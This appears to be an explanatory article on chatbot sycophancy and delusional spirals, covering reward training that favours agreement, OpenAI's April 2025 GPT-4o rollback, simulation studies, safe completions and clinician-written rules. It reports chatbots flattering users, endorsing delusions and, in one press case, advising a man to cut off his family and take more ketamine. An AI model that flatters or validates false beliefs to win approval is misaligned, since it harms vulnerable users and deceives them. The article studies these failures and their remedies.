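# Training chatbots not to affirm delusions, mania or emotional dependence

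## How a chatbot comes to affirm a delusion or encourage dependence

Many people turn to general-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude for advice and company as well as for work. During 2025, journalists, clinicians and lawyers described users who came out of long conversations believing plainly false things, or who had let the chatbot replace family and friends. That year OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers began to train their models to support a distressed person without confirming a false belief or encouraging the person to rely on the chatbot.

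A delusion is a fixed false belief that a person holds against clear evidence. A grandiose delusion concerns the person's own exceptional powers, importance or mission. Mania is a period of abnormally raised or irritable mood and energy, often with little sleep, racing ideas and inflated self-esteem. Psychosis is a broader term for losing touch with reality, and delusions are one sign of it. Odd beliefs are fairly common in the general population. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), drawing on earlier psychiatric research, explains that a delusion's clinical seriousness depends on how much it preoccupies the person, how firmly they hold it and how much distress it brings. A chatbot could therefore do harm by prolonging a belief the person already has and making it feel more certain.

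OpenAI uses "emotional reliance" to mean attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. Other writers call this dependence. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which the user's and the chatbot's messages build on each other and strengthen a false belief. The press often calls this "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) points out that nobody knows what most of the people in the reported cases are suffering from, because there has been no systematic research. Most explanations of the spiral start with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear rather than what is true or useful.

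### How a reward built on approval favours agreement

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Post-training then shapes how it behaves as an assistant. OpenAI describes its own procedure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains the model on ideal replies written by people or existing models, then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal largely determines how the finished assistant behaves.

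Developers often show people two replies, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict those choices. The reward model then scores millions of replies. If people tend to pick the reply that agrees with the person asking, the reward model will tend to score such replies higher. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found signs of this preference in a public set of comparisons. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people preferred, although they also tended to prefer truthful replies.

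Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a preference of this kind grows during training. In their idealised account, training multiplies the starting model's probability of giving each reply by exp(β × r), where r is the reply's reward and β measures how strongly training favours high-reward replies, and then rescales the results to sum to one. As an illustration, suppose the starting model endorses a user's false claim in 20% of its replies and endorsements score one point higher than corrections. With β = 1, the odds of an endorsement rise from 0.25 to 0.68, and the share of endorsing replies doubles to about 40%. If corrections scored higher instead, the same procedure would make endorsements rarer.

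Shapira and colleagues then tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They took trivia questions in which the user states or defends a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Picking the best-scoring of several replies made agreement more frequent on those prompts and less frequent on the rest, as the theory predicts. These percentages cannot be assumed to apply to delusions or to ChatGPT, because the study used mistaken trivia answers and the reward models that score ChatGPT's replies are not public.

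Newer evidence weakens the idea that raters simply like flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how far replies in three public sets of human preferences validated the user, and separately judged whether the user's claim deserved validation. Raters preferred the more validating reply more often than the less validating one, by 10.6 percentage points in one set, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, though ties were the most common outcome in all three. The gap was often widest when the claim deserved validation. For invalid claims on moral or interpersonal matters, results differed sharply between sets. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on anonymous replies, favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while annotators recruited in five countries for a study of diverse values slightly favoured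 the less validating one. So how much raters favour agreement depends on who they are and what the developer asks them to judge.

The problem remains when human raters are replaced with a judge model, a language model that grades another model's replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using grading instructions that stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy, chosen because a judge model was likely to reward agreement as a sign of them. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than with paired instructions that played those values down. The effect is modest and comes from a single model, but it is relevant to any attempt to train chatbots to be warm towards people in distress.

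### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of this kind at a large developer is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. It said the updated model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company listed mental health and emotional over-reliance among its concerns.

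The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A shorter account from the same week, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and calls the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". A thumbs-up records how a person felt about a reply when they read it, and a person in a manic state may feel best about the reply that later does them the most harm.

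The feedback buttons are also suspect because the person who presses them is the one who wrote the message. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that such feedback rewards sycophancy more than independent ratings do, because a rater who shares the user's mistake will prefer to see it confirmed.

In OpenAI's usual checks before launch, automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they worried more about tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests required for a launch tracked sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block one dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and launched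 the model, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B test was poorly suited to resolving the testers' concerns because it measured user approval, which the new reward signal had trained the model to win.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI clearly saw the problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before every conversation. This softened the behaviour without retraining the model. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B results look good.

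Neither account says how heavily the thumbs signal was weighted or how much agreement rose, and OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes. The company also reported that memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, but said it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since found such an effect across 14 models, where placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. The faulty version of GPT-4o was fully in service for only a few days, so it cannot by itself explain spirals that took weeks to develop.

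### The feedback loop between user and chatbot

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that the danger comes from how the user and chatbot interact, not just from the chatbot's sycophancy. The user has human habits of thought, such as favouring evidence that fits an existing belief and attributing a mind to anything that converses well. The chatbot is sycophantic, sounds confident and adapts to whatever the user reveals. When a user voices a suspicion and the chatbot supports it in polished language, the user takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and comes back more certain. Because the chatbot produces each reply from the whole conversation, the user's stronger statement then influences the next reply.

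Dependence grows because a chatbot offers companionship without the risk of rejection or the need for give and take, which may especially attract people with social anxiety. The more time they spend with the chatbot, the fewer chances friends and relatives have to contradict a strange idea. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) lists emotional dependence and romantic delusions about the chatbot among the themes of the reported cases, and describes many of the cases as developing gradually from harmless everyday use.

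To show that the loop can occur at all, Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. One copy played a worker with some degree of paranoia whose team had not invited them to lunch. The other played a chatbot with one of six conversational styles, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. More paranoia in one speaker's message predicted more in the other's next message, in both directions. Because the simulated worker is itself a language model and some of the chatbots were instructed to encourage suspicion, the result describes how GPT-4o-mini adapts and is not evidence about human minds. The researchers, three of whom have posts at Microsoft or Google DeepMind, call many aspects of their proposal speculative. A peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature Mental Health* (Dohnány and colleagues, 2026).

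Their title borrows an old psychiatric term for a delusion that passes from one person to a close companion. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* objects that the comparison is more figurative than accurate, since a chatbot is not ill and has no psychosis to transmit. It adds that the current diagnostic manuals no longer list such shared delusions as a separate condition. These objections apply more to the name than to the mechanism, which only requires that the user's and the chatbot's messages influence each other.

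A chatbot may supply the content of a delusion without necessarily causing it, as radio and television did in earlier cases. A person sliding into psychosis might have followed the same course whatever the chatbot wrote. To test whether the chatbot has an influence, Mehta and colleagues studied 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had gone through severe delusional episodes. They used a language model to mark whether each message endorsed a delusion. They then fitted a statistical model in which each endorsement raises the odds of further endorsements by either party, with an effect that fades turn by turn. The model fit the data much worse when they removed the chatbot's influence on the user.

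Users influenced the chatbot strongly but briefly, while the chatbot's influence on users was weaker and lasted longer. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest average influence, roughly tripling the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. Discussions of sycophancy tend to overlook this effect. This evidence suggests that a model has to be able to back out of an endorsement as well as avoid making the first one.

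The study's participants were volunteers recruited through media contacts and a support group for people who feel harmed by chatbots, so the findings can't be generalized to typical users. The automatic labels were rough, and about a third of the user messages marked as delusional did not match the usual verdict of human raters. The study also measured influence by whether one party's messages helped predict the other's, which does not prove causation, and an experiment that could prove it would have to induce delusions on purpose.

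### Why agreement can mislead a rational user

A person may come to believe a flatterer even if she reasons clearly. Suppose a hypothetical user gives a belief a 10% probability of being true, and treats each agreement from a chatbot as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, because she thinks the chatbot is twice as likely to agree if the belief is true as if it is false. Her odds start at 1 to 9 and double with each agreement.

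| Agreements so far | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 2 : 9 | 18% |
| 2 | 4 : 9 | 31% |
| 3 | 8 : 9 | 47% |
| 4 | 16 : 9 | 64% |
| 5 | 32 : 9 | 78% |

The user did the arithmetic correctly but used the wrong likelihood ratio. A bot that always agrees is as likely to agree with a false belief as with a true one, so the ratio is 1 and her belief should have stayed at 10%. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) similarly argues that when a chatbot picks examples to fit the user's hypothesis, each one raises her confidence without bringing her closer to the truth.

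Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) formally modeled this intuition in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. The user in the model is an ideal Bayesian, meaning that she revises her beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require. She considers a question with one true and one false answer, and starts at 50% on each. In each round she voices one of the answers, choosing at random in proportion to her current belief. The bot privately draws two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the truth with probability 3/5, and reports on one of them. She then updates her belief. With probability π the bot is sycophantic and makes whatever report, true or invented, best supports the answer she has just voiced. Otherwise it picks one piece at random and reports it honestly. The bot is not trying to persuade her of either answer in particular. If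 she trusts the bot, each report multiplies the odds she gives the answer it supports by 1.5. Twelve more reports for the falsehood than against it therefore take her past 99% confidence in it, the level that Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic spiral.

They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π. With an honest bot, catastrophic spirals hardly ever occurred. They became significantly more common at π = 0.1 and reached half of all conversations at π = 1, where the bot's reports contain no information and the outcome depends on which answer the user voices early on. A bot that invented reports at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also misled users, but less often. The sycophantic bot misled them more often because its reports make the user more likely to voice the same answer next time, which leads the bot to support that answer again.

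Chandra and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to stop the bot from saying anything false. This made spirals rarer, but they still became more common as π rose, because the bot could choose which true facts to present. When the user states the falsehood, a bot that doesn't select its facts offers a supporting one 40% of the time. A bot that can choose between two facts can offer a supporting one 64% of the time.

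The second remedy is to warn the user. She knows the bot's strategy but not how often it is sycophantic (π), so she infers that rate along with the answer to the question. The warning helps a great deal, but catastrophic spirals are still significantly more frequent than with an honest bot when π is between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that range, the flattery is obvious enough that she learns to discount it. Within it, she has reason to give the bot some trust because it is honest most of the time, and its flattery can therefore still mislead her. With both remedies together, the risk remains higher than with an honest bot when π is 0.2 or above. Oddly, the warned user fares worse with a bot that selects true facts than with one that invents facts, probably because selection is harder to detect.

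Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, have since redescribed the process as one in which a user's opinion can switch between two stable states, one of them delusional.

The strength of this evidence is debatable. Chandra and colleagues present the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people can resist, but real people are also stubborn, get bored and log off. The simulated user hears only from the bot and starts undecided, whereas most people would start nearly certain that they had not overturned mathematics. A stronger prior belief in the truth lowers the rate of spirals throughout the model. These objections don't change the finding that neither accuracy nor a warning label removes the risk while the chatbot still favors replies that agree with the user, so developers have to train against the agreement itself.

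### The cases of 2025 and the pressure on developers

Two men's experiences became the standard examples. Chandra and colleagues summarise both from press reports. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he cut ties with his family and took more ketamine. Allan Brooks came to believe that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men suspected at some point that the chatbot was flattering them but kept their beliefs, much like the warned user in the model.

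Their chat transcripts show what the men and the chatbots wrote. Similar language appears in many other users' chats. In the logs studied in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. However, transcripts cannot show whether either man would have fallen ill without a chatbot. Dohnány and colleagues, two of whom saw similar patterns among patients with emerging psychosis and mania in British clinics, also caution that cause is difficult to infer from such reports.

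The Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel harmed by chatbots, had documented almost 300 cases by the time Chandra and colleagues wrote. These cases were reported to the group and don't share a common diagnosis. Press reports linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths, and families had filed five wrongful-death lawsuits against AI companies. These lawsuits allege that the companies' conduct caused the deaths, but filing a lawsuit doesn't prove the allegation.

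The reports still had political effects. The *New York Times* article about Torres and others prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the GPT-4o update, and at a Senate hearing in 2025 Senator Amy Klobuchar said that chatbots "are frequently designed to tell users what they want to hear". In August, just after replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) earlier than planned, citing "recent heartbreaking cases" of people who had used ChatGPT during acute crises. The company conceded that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, which is where spirals happen.

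OpenAI also admitted that those safeguards had concentrated on acute self-harm and left a gap. It gave the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and says enthusiastically that he is invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might fail to detect the danger or treat the remark as play, and it could subtly reinforce the idea by asking him more about it. OpenAI planned to update GPT-5 so that it would explain the danger of sleep deprivation and recommend rest.

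The new training is meant to produce replies that acknowledge what the person feels without confirming the belief. The replies should also point the person towards friends, family or a clinician.

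## What OpenAI changed, and what the clinicians contributed

After the failure of April 2025, OpenAI dealt with sycophancy by adjusting the system prompt and withdrawing the faulty update. With GPT-5, released on 7 August, it addressed the problem in training instead. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model, explains that a system prompt is easy to change but affects replies less than post-training does.

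GPT-5 has a fast model that answers most questions and a slower reasoning model that works through a problem at length before replying. Software called a router sends each request to one of the two.

### Scoring sycophancy as part of the reward

OpenAI took conversations representative of real use, scored the model's replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. Shapira and colleagues' idealised account of training shows how such a signal can reduce sycophancy. Suppose again that a starting model endorses a user's false claim in 20% of its replies. With β = 1, if endorsements score one point lower than corrections, their share falls to about 8%. When they scored one point higher, it rose to about 40%. In practice the sycophancy score is only one part of the reward, so its effect depends on its weight relative to the other parts, including any that reflect what users like.

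The company then tested the models on a fixed set of messages that resemble real traffic and could draw out a bad reply. On a scale where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast GPT-5 model 0.052 and the reasoning model 0.040. In a random sample of replies from early A/B tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users, though OpenAI called these live figures preliminary.

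Both comparisons show a drop, but they cannot show how much of it the reward caused, because GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways. OpenAI also does not explain what a score of 0.052 means, or whether the same grader supplied both the training signal and the test result. If it did, the model may have partly learned that grader's scoring patterns.

A fall in everyday flattery is also weak evidence that a model handles delusions better. A model could stop praising weak essays and still go along with a user who believes he is being watched. OpenAI treated emotional dependency and mental distress as separate problems that it was still researching, and said they were hard to measure because they seemed rare. Later in August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave non-ideal replies in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. The improvement in sycophancy was much larger, although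 the two measures are not directly comparable.

### Safe completions

OpenAI also changed its method of safety training with GPT-5. Earlier models learned to sort requests into those they should answer and those they should refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the new method, which is based on the safety of the reply instead of the intent behind the request.

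Training has two stages. In the first, OpenAI adds a written safety policy to a user's message and tells a model to consult the policy before answering. The company records the model's reasoning and answer, and a judge model that can read the policy removes unsafe examples. OpenAI then trains the new model on the remaining reasoning and answers, paired with the original messages but not the policy, so that it learns to apply the policy without seeing it. The new model also learns to choose between a full answer, a limited answer that stays within the policy, and a refusal that offers an alternative.

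The second stage is reinforcement learning. Two reward models score each reply, one for helpfulness (h) and one for safety (s), both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

A reply can get a high h directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by serving the user's underlying well-being and goals, for instance with a well-explained refusal and a better suggestion. Suppose the sleepless, "invincible" driver from OpenAI's example asks for a route. The scores below are invented to show the arithmetic.

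| Reply | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheers him on and plans the route | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Refuses in one line | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Explains the danger, urges sleep and offers to plan the trip afterwards | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

Because the formula multiplies the scores, an unsafe reply scores low even if its tone is helpful, and a curt refusal scores close to zero. This suits conversations with distressed people, where refusing to talk may itself do harm.

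However, this method depends on what the policy counts as unsafe. If the policy covers instructions for weapons but not delusions, a reply that warmly explores a grandiose idea is scored as fully safe and probably as very helpful. OpenAI therefore needed written standards for delusion and dependence before a method like this could address either.

The published tests do not cover these subjects. Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic about wrongdoing, erotic content, hate speech and private data. In one controlled comparison, they trained two models that differed only in their safety training, one using safe completion and the other using refusal. On prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. Average safety scores were similar,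 at 0.90 and 0.87. On such topics, a model can often make its reply safer by leaving out detail. That doesn't work when a user asks whether aircraft are reading his mind, because even a vague yes confirms the belief.

### The update of 3 October 2025

The written standards came with an update to GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the launch date as 3 October and compares the new version with the 15 August version. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, gives a fuller explanation. It describes a five-step process: define the problem, begin to measure it, validate the approach with outside experts, mitigate the risks, and continue measuring.

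To define the problem, OpenAI mapped different types of harm and chose to start its mental health work with psychosis and mania. It reasoned that these emergencies are relatively common and have intense symptoms, and that its work on suicide already covered the most acute form of depression. The definition also includes milder signs, such as an isolated delusion in someone who otherwise seems well. For emotional reliance, the company had to distinguish healthy use from an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of the rest of a person's life. Enjoying the chatbot's company does not count as a problem in itself.

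These definitions went into what OpenAI calls taxonomies, which are detailed guides that describe the features of a type of sensitive conversation and what good and bad replies to it look like.

These conversations are hard to measure because they are so rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is about 100 in a million. A detector that caught 90 of those 100 but wrongly flagged 1% of all other messages would raise about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. OpenAI says it accepts some false alarms to avoid missing too many real cases. Because small changes in the detector can change the estimates a lot, the company also built test sets from difficult conversations, which do not depend on finding rare cases in live traffic.

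Outside mental health and safety experts then reviewed the definitions and policies. OpenAI post-trained the model and changed the product around it to mitigate the risks. When it measured again, it reported large improvements on its own tests, in clinicians' ratings and in live traffic. It also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for future models.

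### How a taxonomy can both teach and grade

OpenAI uses the taxonomies to teach the model and to track its performance. A taxonomy can serve both purposes because it describes a good reply in enough detail for someone else to recognise one. Clinicians can write example answers that follow it, and the company can train on those answers. A judge model can also use it to check whether a new reply fits the description. The taxonomy becomes part of the reward if the judge's verdict is used as a score in training, while a verdict given after training is a test result.

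The safe-completion method is one way of doing this, since it uses the same written policy for the example answers, the filtering and the safety score. OpenAI has not confirmed that it used exactly this procedure with the mental health taxonomies in October. The link is clearer in later models. The company's 2026 safety report on GPT-6 Astra places its rules on teenagers' emotional reliance under safe completions.

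Using the same standard to train and test a model makes training consistent, but it also hides the standard's mistakes. Suppose a taxonomy requires the model to express concern and mention a therapist, but has no rule against developing the user's theory. A model could do both, keep refining the theory, and still pass. More training would make that pattern more common and raise the test score. Only someone judging by a different standard, or watching what happens to users, would notice the problem, so it matters who wrote the taxonomies and who checked them.

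### What the clinicians did

The clinicians came from OpenAI's Global Physician Network, a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them, all psychiatrists, psychologists or primary care practitioners, helped with the work on sensitive conversations in the months before the October announcement. In early August, OpenAI had said that over 90 physicians in more than 30 countries had helped it write rubrics (lists of grading criteria) for complex, multi-turn conversations (9to5Mac, 2025).

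OpenAI says that each of the 170 clinicians did at least one of four kinds of work. Some wrote ideal replies to mental health prompts. Some wrote clinical analyses of the model's replies, which could identify faults that a simple pass or fail would miss. Others rated the safety of replies from different models or gave general advice on the approach. Some of the 170 may therefore have only commented on the overall plan, without writing any training material.

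Of the four tasks, writing ideal replies is probably the most direct way to influence the model, because OpenAI's post-training begins with such examples. The model could, for instance, learn to imitate the balance of sympathy and disagreement in a psychiatrist's reply to a frightened user. OpenAI does not say how many of the clinicians' replies it used, or whether it trained on them directly or used them to guide the taxonomies.

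The clinicians' ratings could also have shaped training, though OpenAI presents them mainly as a check on the results. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies from the new and older models and preferred the new model's. OpenAI also reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 sample replies to health questions in general, and that their feedback becomes rubrics and evaluation criteria. A rubric can apply one doctor's judgement to far more replies than the doctor could read, but it leaves out whatever the doctor didn't manage to put into words.

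Two clinicians judging the same reply agreed on whether it was desirable in 71–77% of cases. When they disagreed, someone at OpenAI had to decide which clinical view the model would learn. The company says it studies these disagreements to align the model with sound clinical judgement, but does not say who makes the final decision when experts differ.

In October OpenAI also set up an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI to help define healthy use for people of all ages. The council has mostly informed product features such as parental controls, while the clinicians' network still evaluates how the models behave.

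### The rules on beliefs and relationships

On the day it explained the October update, OpenAI published a new version of its *Model Spec* (2025), the public rulebook for how its models should behave. A section that had dealt with self-harm now covers delusions and mania as well. It instructs the assistant to acknowledge what the user feels but not to affirm or escalate "any ungrounded belief that might lead to mental or emotional distress". The assistant should also try to recognise possible signs of delusion or mania and respond "safely and empathetically".

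A new section, "Respect real-world ties", deals with dependence. It bars any relationship with the user that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". The assistant may still be warm, and some users may see it as a companion, but it must not initiate greater closeness, for example by flirting first.

Both sections have root authority, OpenAI's highest level, so no instruction from a user or a company building on its models can override them. A business could not legitimately tell the model to act as a companion that discourages users from seeing their friends, and a user could not turn the rule off by asking the model to agree with everything. A neighbouring section on supportive conversation has lower authority. Under it, the assistant must not diagnose or recommend particular treatments, and must never change the subject or leave the conversation.

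The examples show how OpenAI wants the model to apply the rule on beliefs. One user writes, without obvious distress, that television newscasters can read his thoughts. The approved reply says he seems to have noticed a strong link, suggests that minds can find patterns in coincidences, and asks whether the newscasters have ever said things that didn't match his thoughts. Another user reports the same belief but adds that the experience is stressful and asks why the newscasters are targeting her. OpenAI marks the same reply down here for missing her distress. The reply it approves instead gives stress as a possible explanation, suggests talking to a clinician or someone she trusts, and lists crisis contacts.

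Neither approved reply says outright that the belief is false. The questions in the first reply might help the user test the belief himself, but its opening almost grants that the link exists. A user who wants confirmation could remember only the opening.

The mania example also requires the model to withhold an ordinary service. A user who hasn't slept for two nights feels close to universal truths and asks for the cheapest flight to Iceland the next day. In the approved reply, the model acknowledges the user's energy, says the decision might be impulsive, and encourages the user to rest and talk to a professional or a loved one. It does not search for flights. The same request from a well-rested tourist would be harmless, so the rule works only if the model can tell the two apart.

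The examples on relationships are more permissive. When a user admits to romantic feelings for the assistant, the assistant's approved reply is that this is natural and acceptable as long as it does not affect real relationships or lead the person to withdraw. In the forbidden reply, the assistant claims to feel a special connection too. When another user is thinking of cutting off all his friends, the assistant should accept that a short break can help, warn that isolation may make him lonelier, and suggest telling a friend how he feels.

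OpenAI presents the additions as a clearer statement of long-standing goals. They appeared more than three weeks after the updated model was released, so they describe what the company wanted from its training but are not evidence that the training achieved it. OpenAI cautions that its deployed models do not yet fully follow the rulebook.

### Two sample replies, sentence by sentence

OpenAI also published two replies in the style it teaches the updated model. The longer one is to a frightened user who writes, after many earlier messages, that aircraft are targeting him, stealing his thoughts and inserting new ones. The other is to a user who says she prefers talking to AI over real people. The table sorts the replies' main sentences by purpose.

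| Function | Reply about the aircraft | Reply about preferring AI |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges | Thanks the user for sharing his feelings; "you're clearly scared and under a lot of stress" | "I'm really glad you enjoy talking with me" |
| Contradicts | "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts"; "your thoughts are 100% your own" | "I'm here to add to the good things people give you, not replace them" |
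| Gives another view | People can feel targeted when anxious; the brain looks for patterns in confusing events | People can surprise her, challenge her and show care beyond words on a screen |
| Redirects | Breathing and attention exercises; a professional, doctor, friend or relative; a US crisis line | "you deserve connection with others too" |
| Continues the chat | Asks what feels most frightening | Asks why talking to the assistant feels easier |

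The aircraft reply acknowledges the user's fear, then immediately rejects his claim that something in the sky put thoughts in his head. It still allows that something he saw there may seem unexplained. This separation is useful because the model can confidently reject the claim about his thoughts without being able to identify what flew over his house.

This is much blunter than the approved newscaster replies in the Model Spec, even though the users' beliefs are similar. OpenAI has not explained the difference, so it is unclear from the two documents how firmly it wants the model to disagree. The difference may reflect the severity of the case, or the disagreement among clinicians seen in their ratings. Gentle questions can leave a belief in place, but a flat denial can convince a suspicious person that the chatbot is part of the plot.

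The aircraft reply has other possible weaknesses. It reassures the user that he is not "crazy" by telling him that he is paying very close attention. Someone who believes that aircraft are following him could take this as praise for his vigilance. The reply also attributes his experience mostly to stress, which avoids a diagnosis, as the Model Spec requires, but could make a serious illness sound routine. It suggests seeing a doctor only near the end of a long message.

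The answer to the woman who prefers AI contradicts her much less. It corrects only the idea that a chatbot could replace people, and never says that her preference is a problem. It also promises that the assistant will be available whenever she wants to talk. Like the aircraft reply, it ends with a question that invites her to continue. Such a question may help a person reflect on why other people feel difficult, but it also prolongs the conversation with the chatbot right after the reply has recommended human company.

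OpenAI chose both examples and did not publish an older model's replies to the same messages. The examples show the style the company was aiming for, but not how much the replies had changed or how often the model achieves that style.

### Measures outside the model's training

OpenAI made other changes to the ChatGPT product, and these can affect a user even when the model itself has learned nothing new.

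| Measure | Introduced | What sets it off | Delusion or dependence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break reminders | August 2025 | Long sessions | Indirectly, by limiting time |
| Routing to other models | September 2025 (tests) | Sensitive or emotional topics | Probably both |
| Trusted Contact | May 2026 | Serious concern about self-harm | No |
| Safety summaries | May 2026 | Serious risk of self-harm, suicide or harm to others | No |

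OpenAI announced the reminders, which suggest a pause after long use, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It said there that it does not try to hold people's attention or judge success by time spent, and that it watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. A dependent user also returns every day, so this measure cannot distinguish dependence from usefulness. According to 9to5Mac, OpenAI also said in the announcement that ChatGPT would stop answering yes or no to questions such as whether to end a relationship and would help users think them through.

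Routing lets OpenAI protect people who use a model it has not retrained. On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. In the passage Reece (2025) quoted on his blog, OpenAI gives signs of acute distress as an example and says the switch would happen whichever model the person had chosen. By the end of the month, OpenAI was testing the system. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reposted by Willison (2025) that the switch is temporary, applies to single messages and may be to either a reasoning model or GPT-5. ChatGPT names the active model only if the user asks.

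Turley was responding to strong reactions from users of GPT-4o. Such complaints are likely because genuine emergencies are rare, so a router that catches most of them will also divert many ordinary conversations about feelings. To people attached to GPT-4o, a change of model mid-conversation could feel like suddenly talking to a different person. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, which ended the need to route its users elsewhere.

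Trusted Contact lets an adult name one other adult whom OpenAI may alert. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), automated monitoring first looks for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern. ChatGPT then tells the user that it may notify the contact and encourages the user to reach out to them directly. A small team of trained reviewers decides whether to send the alert, and OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour. The alert says only that self-harm came up in a worrying way, and includes no part of the chat. A contact who could question a user's growing delusion would receive no alert unless the user also talked about self-harm.

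*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes safety summaries, which address risks that develop over several conversations. They are short factual notes written by a model trained for safety reasoning. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a summary, how much earlier conversation it should draw on and how long the model should take it into account. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use the notes carefully.

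This approach seems well suited to delusional spirals, because they often take weeks and a single odd message may look harmless without the ones before it. But OpenAI restricted the summaries to suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and it mentions only biology and cybersecurity as possible extensions. ChatGPT's ordinary memory, which OpenAI found can sometimes make sycophancy worse, isn't limited to particular topics. A user's grand theory may therefore carry over from one conversation to the next without any note that it looked like a delusion.

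### From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

Since October 2025, OpenAI's changes have focused on teenagers, longer conversations and tone. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (OpenAI, December 2025) sets out principles for users aged 13 to 17, such as encouraging offline relationships and putting safety first even when it conflicts with other goals. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft. OpenAI also began introducing a model that predicts whether an account belongs to a minor. When the prediction is uncertain, OpenAI applies the rules for teenagers.

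In February 2026 OpenAI turned to long conversations, where it had admitted that its safeguards could weaken. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) mentions new evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health. The post also reports that a California court had brought a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT together in one proceeding.

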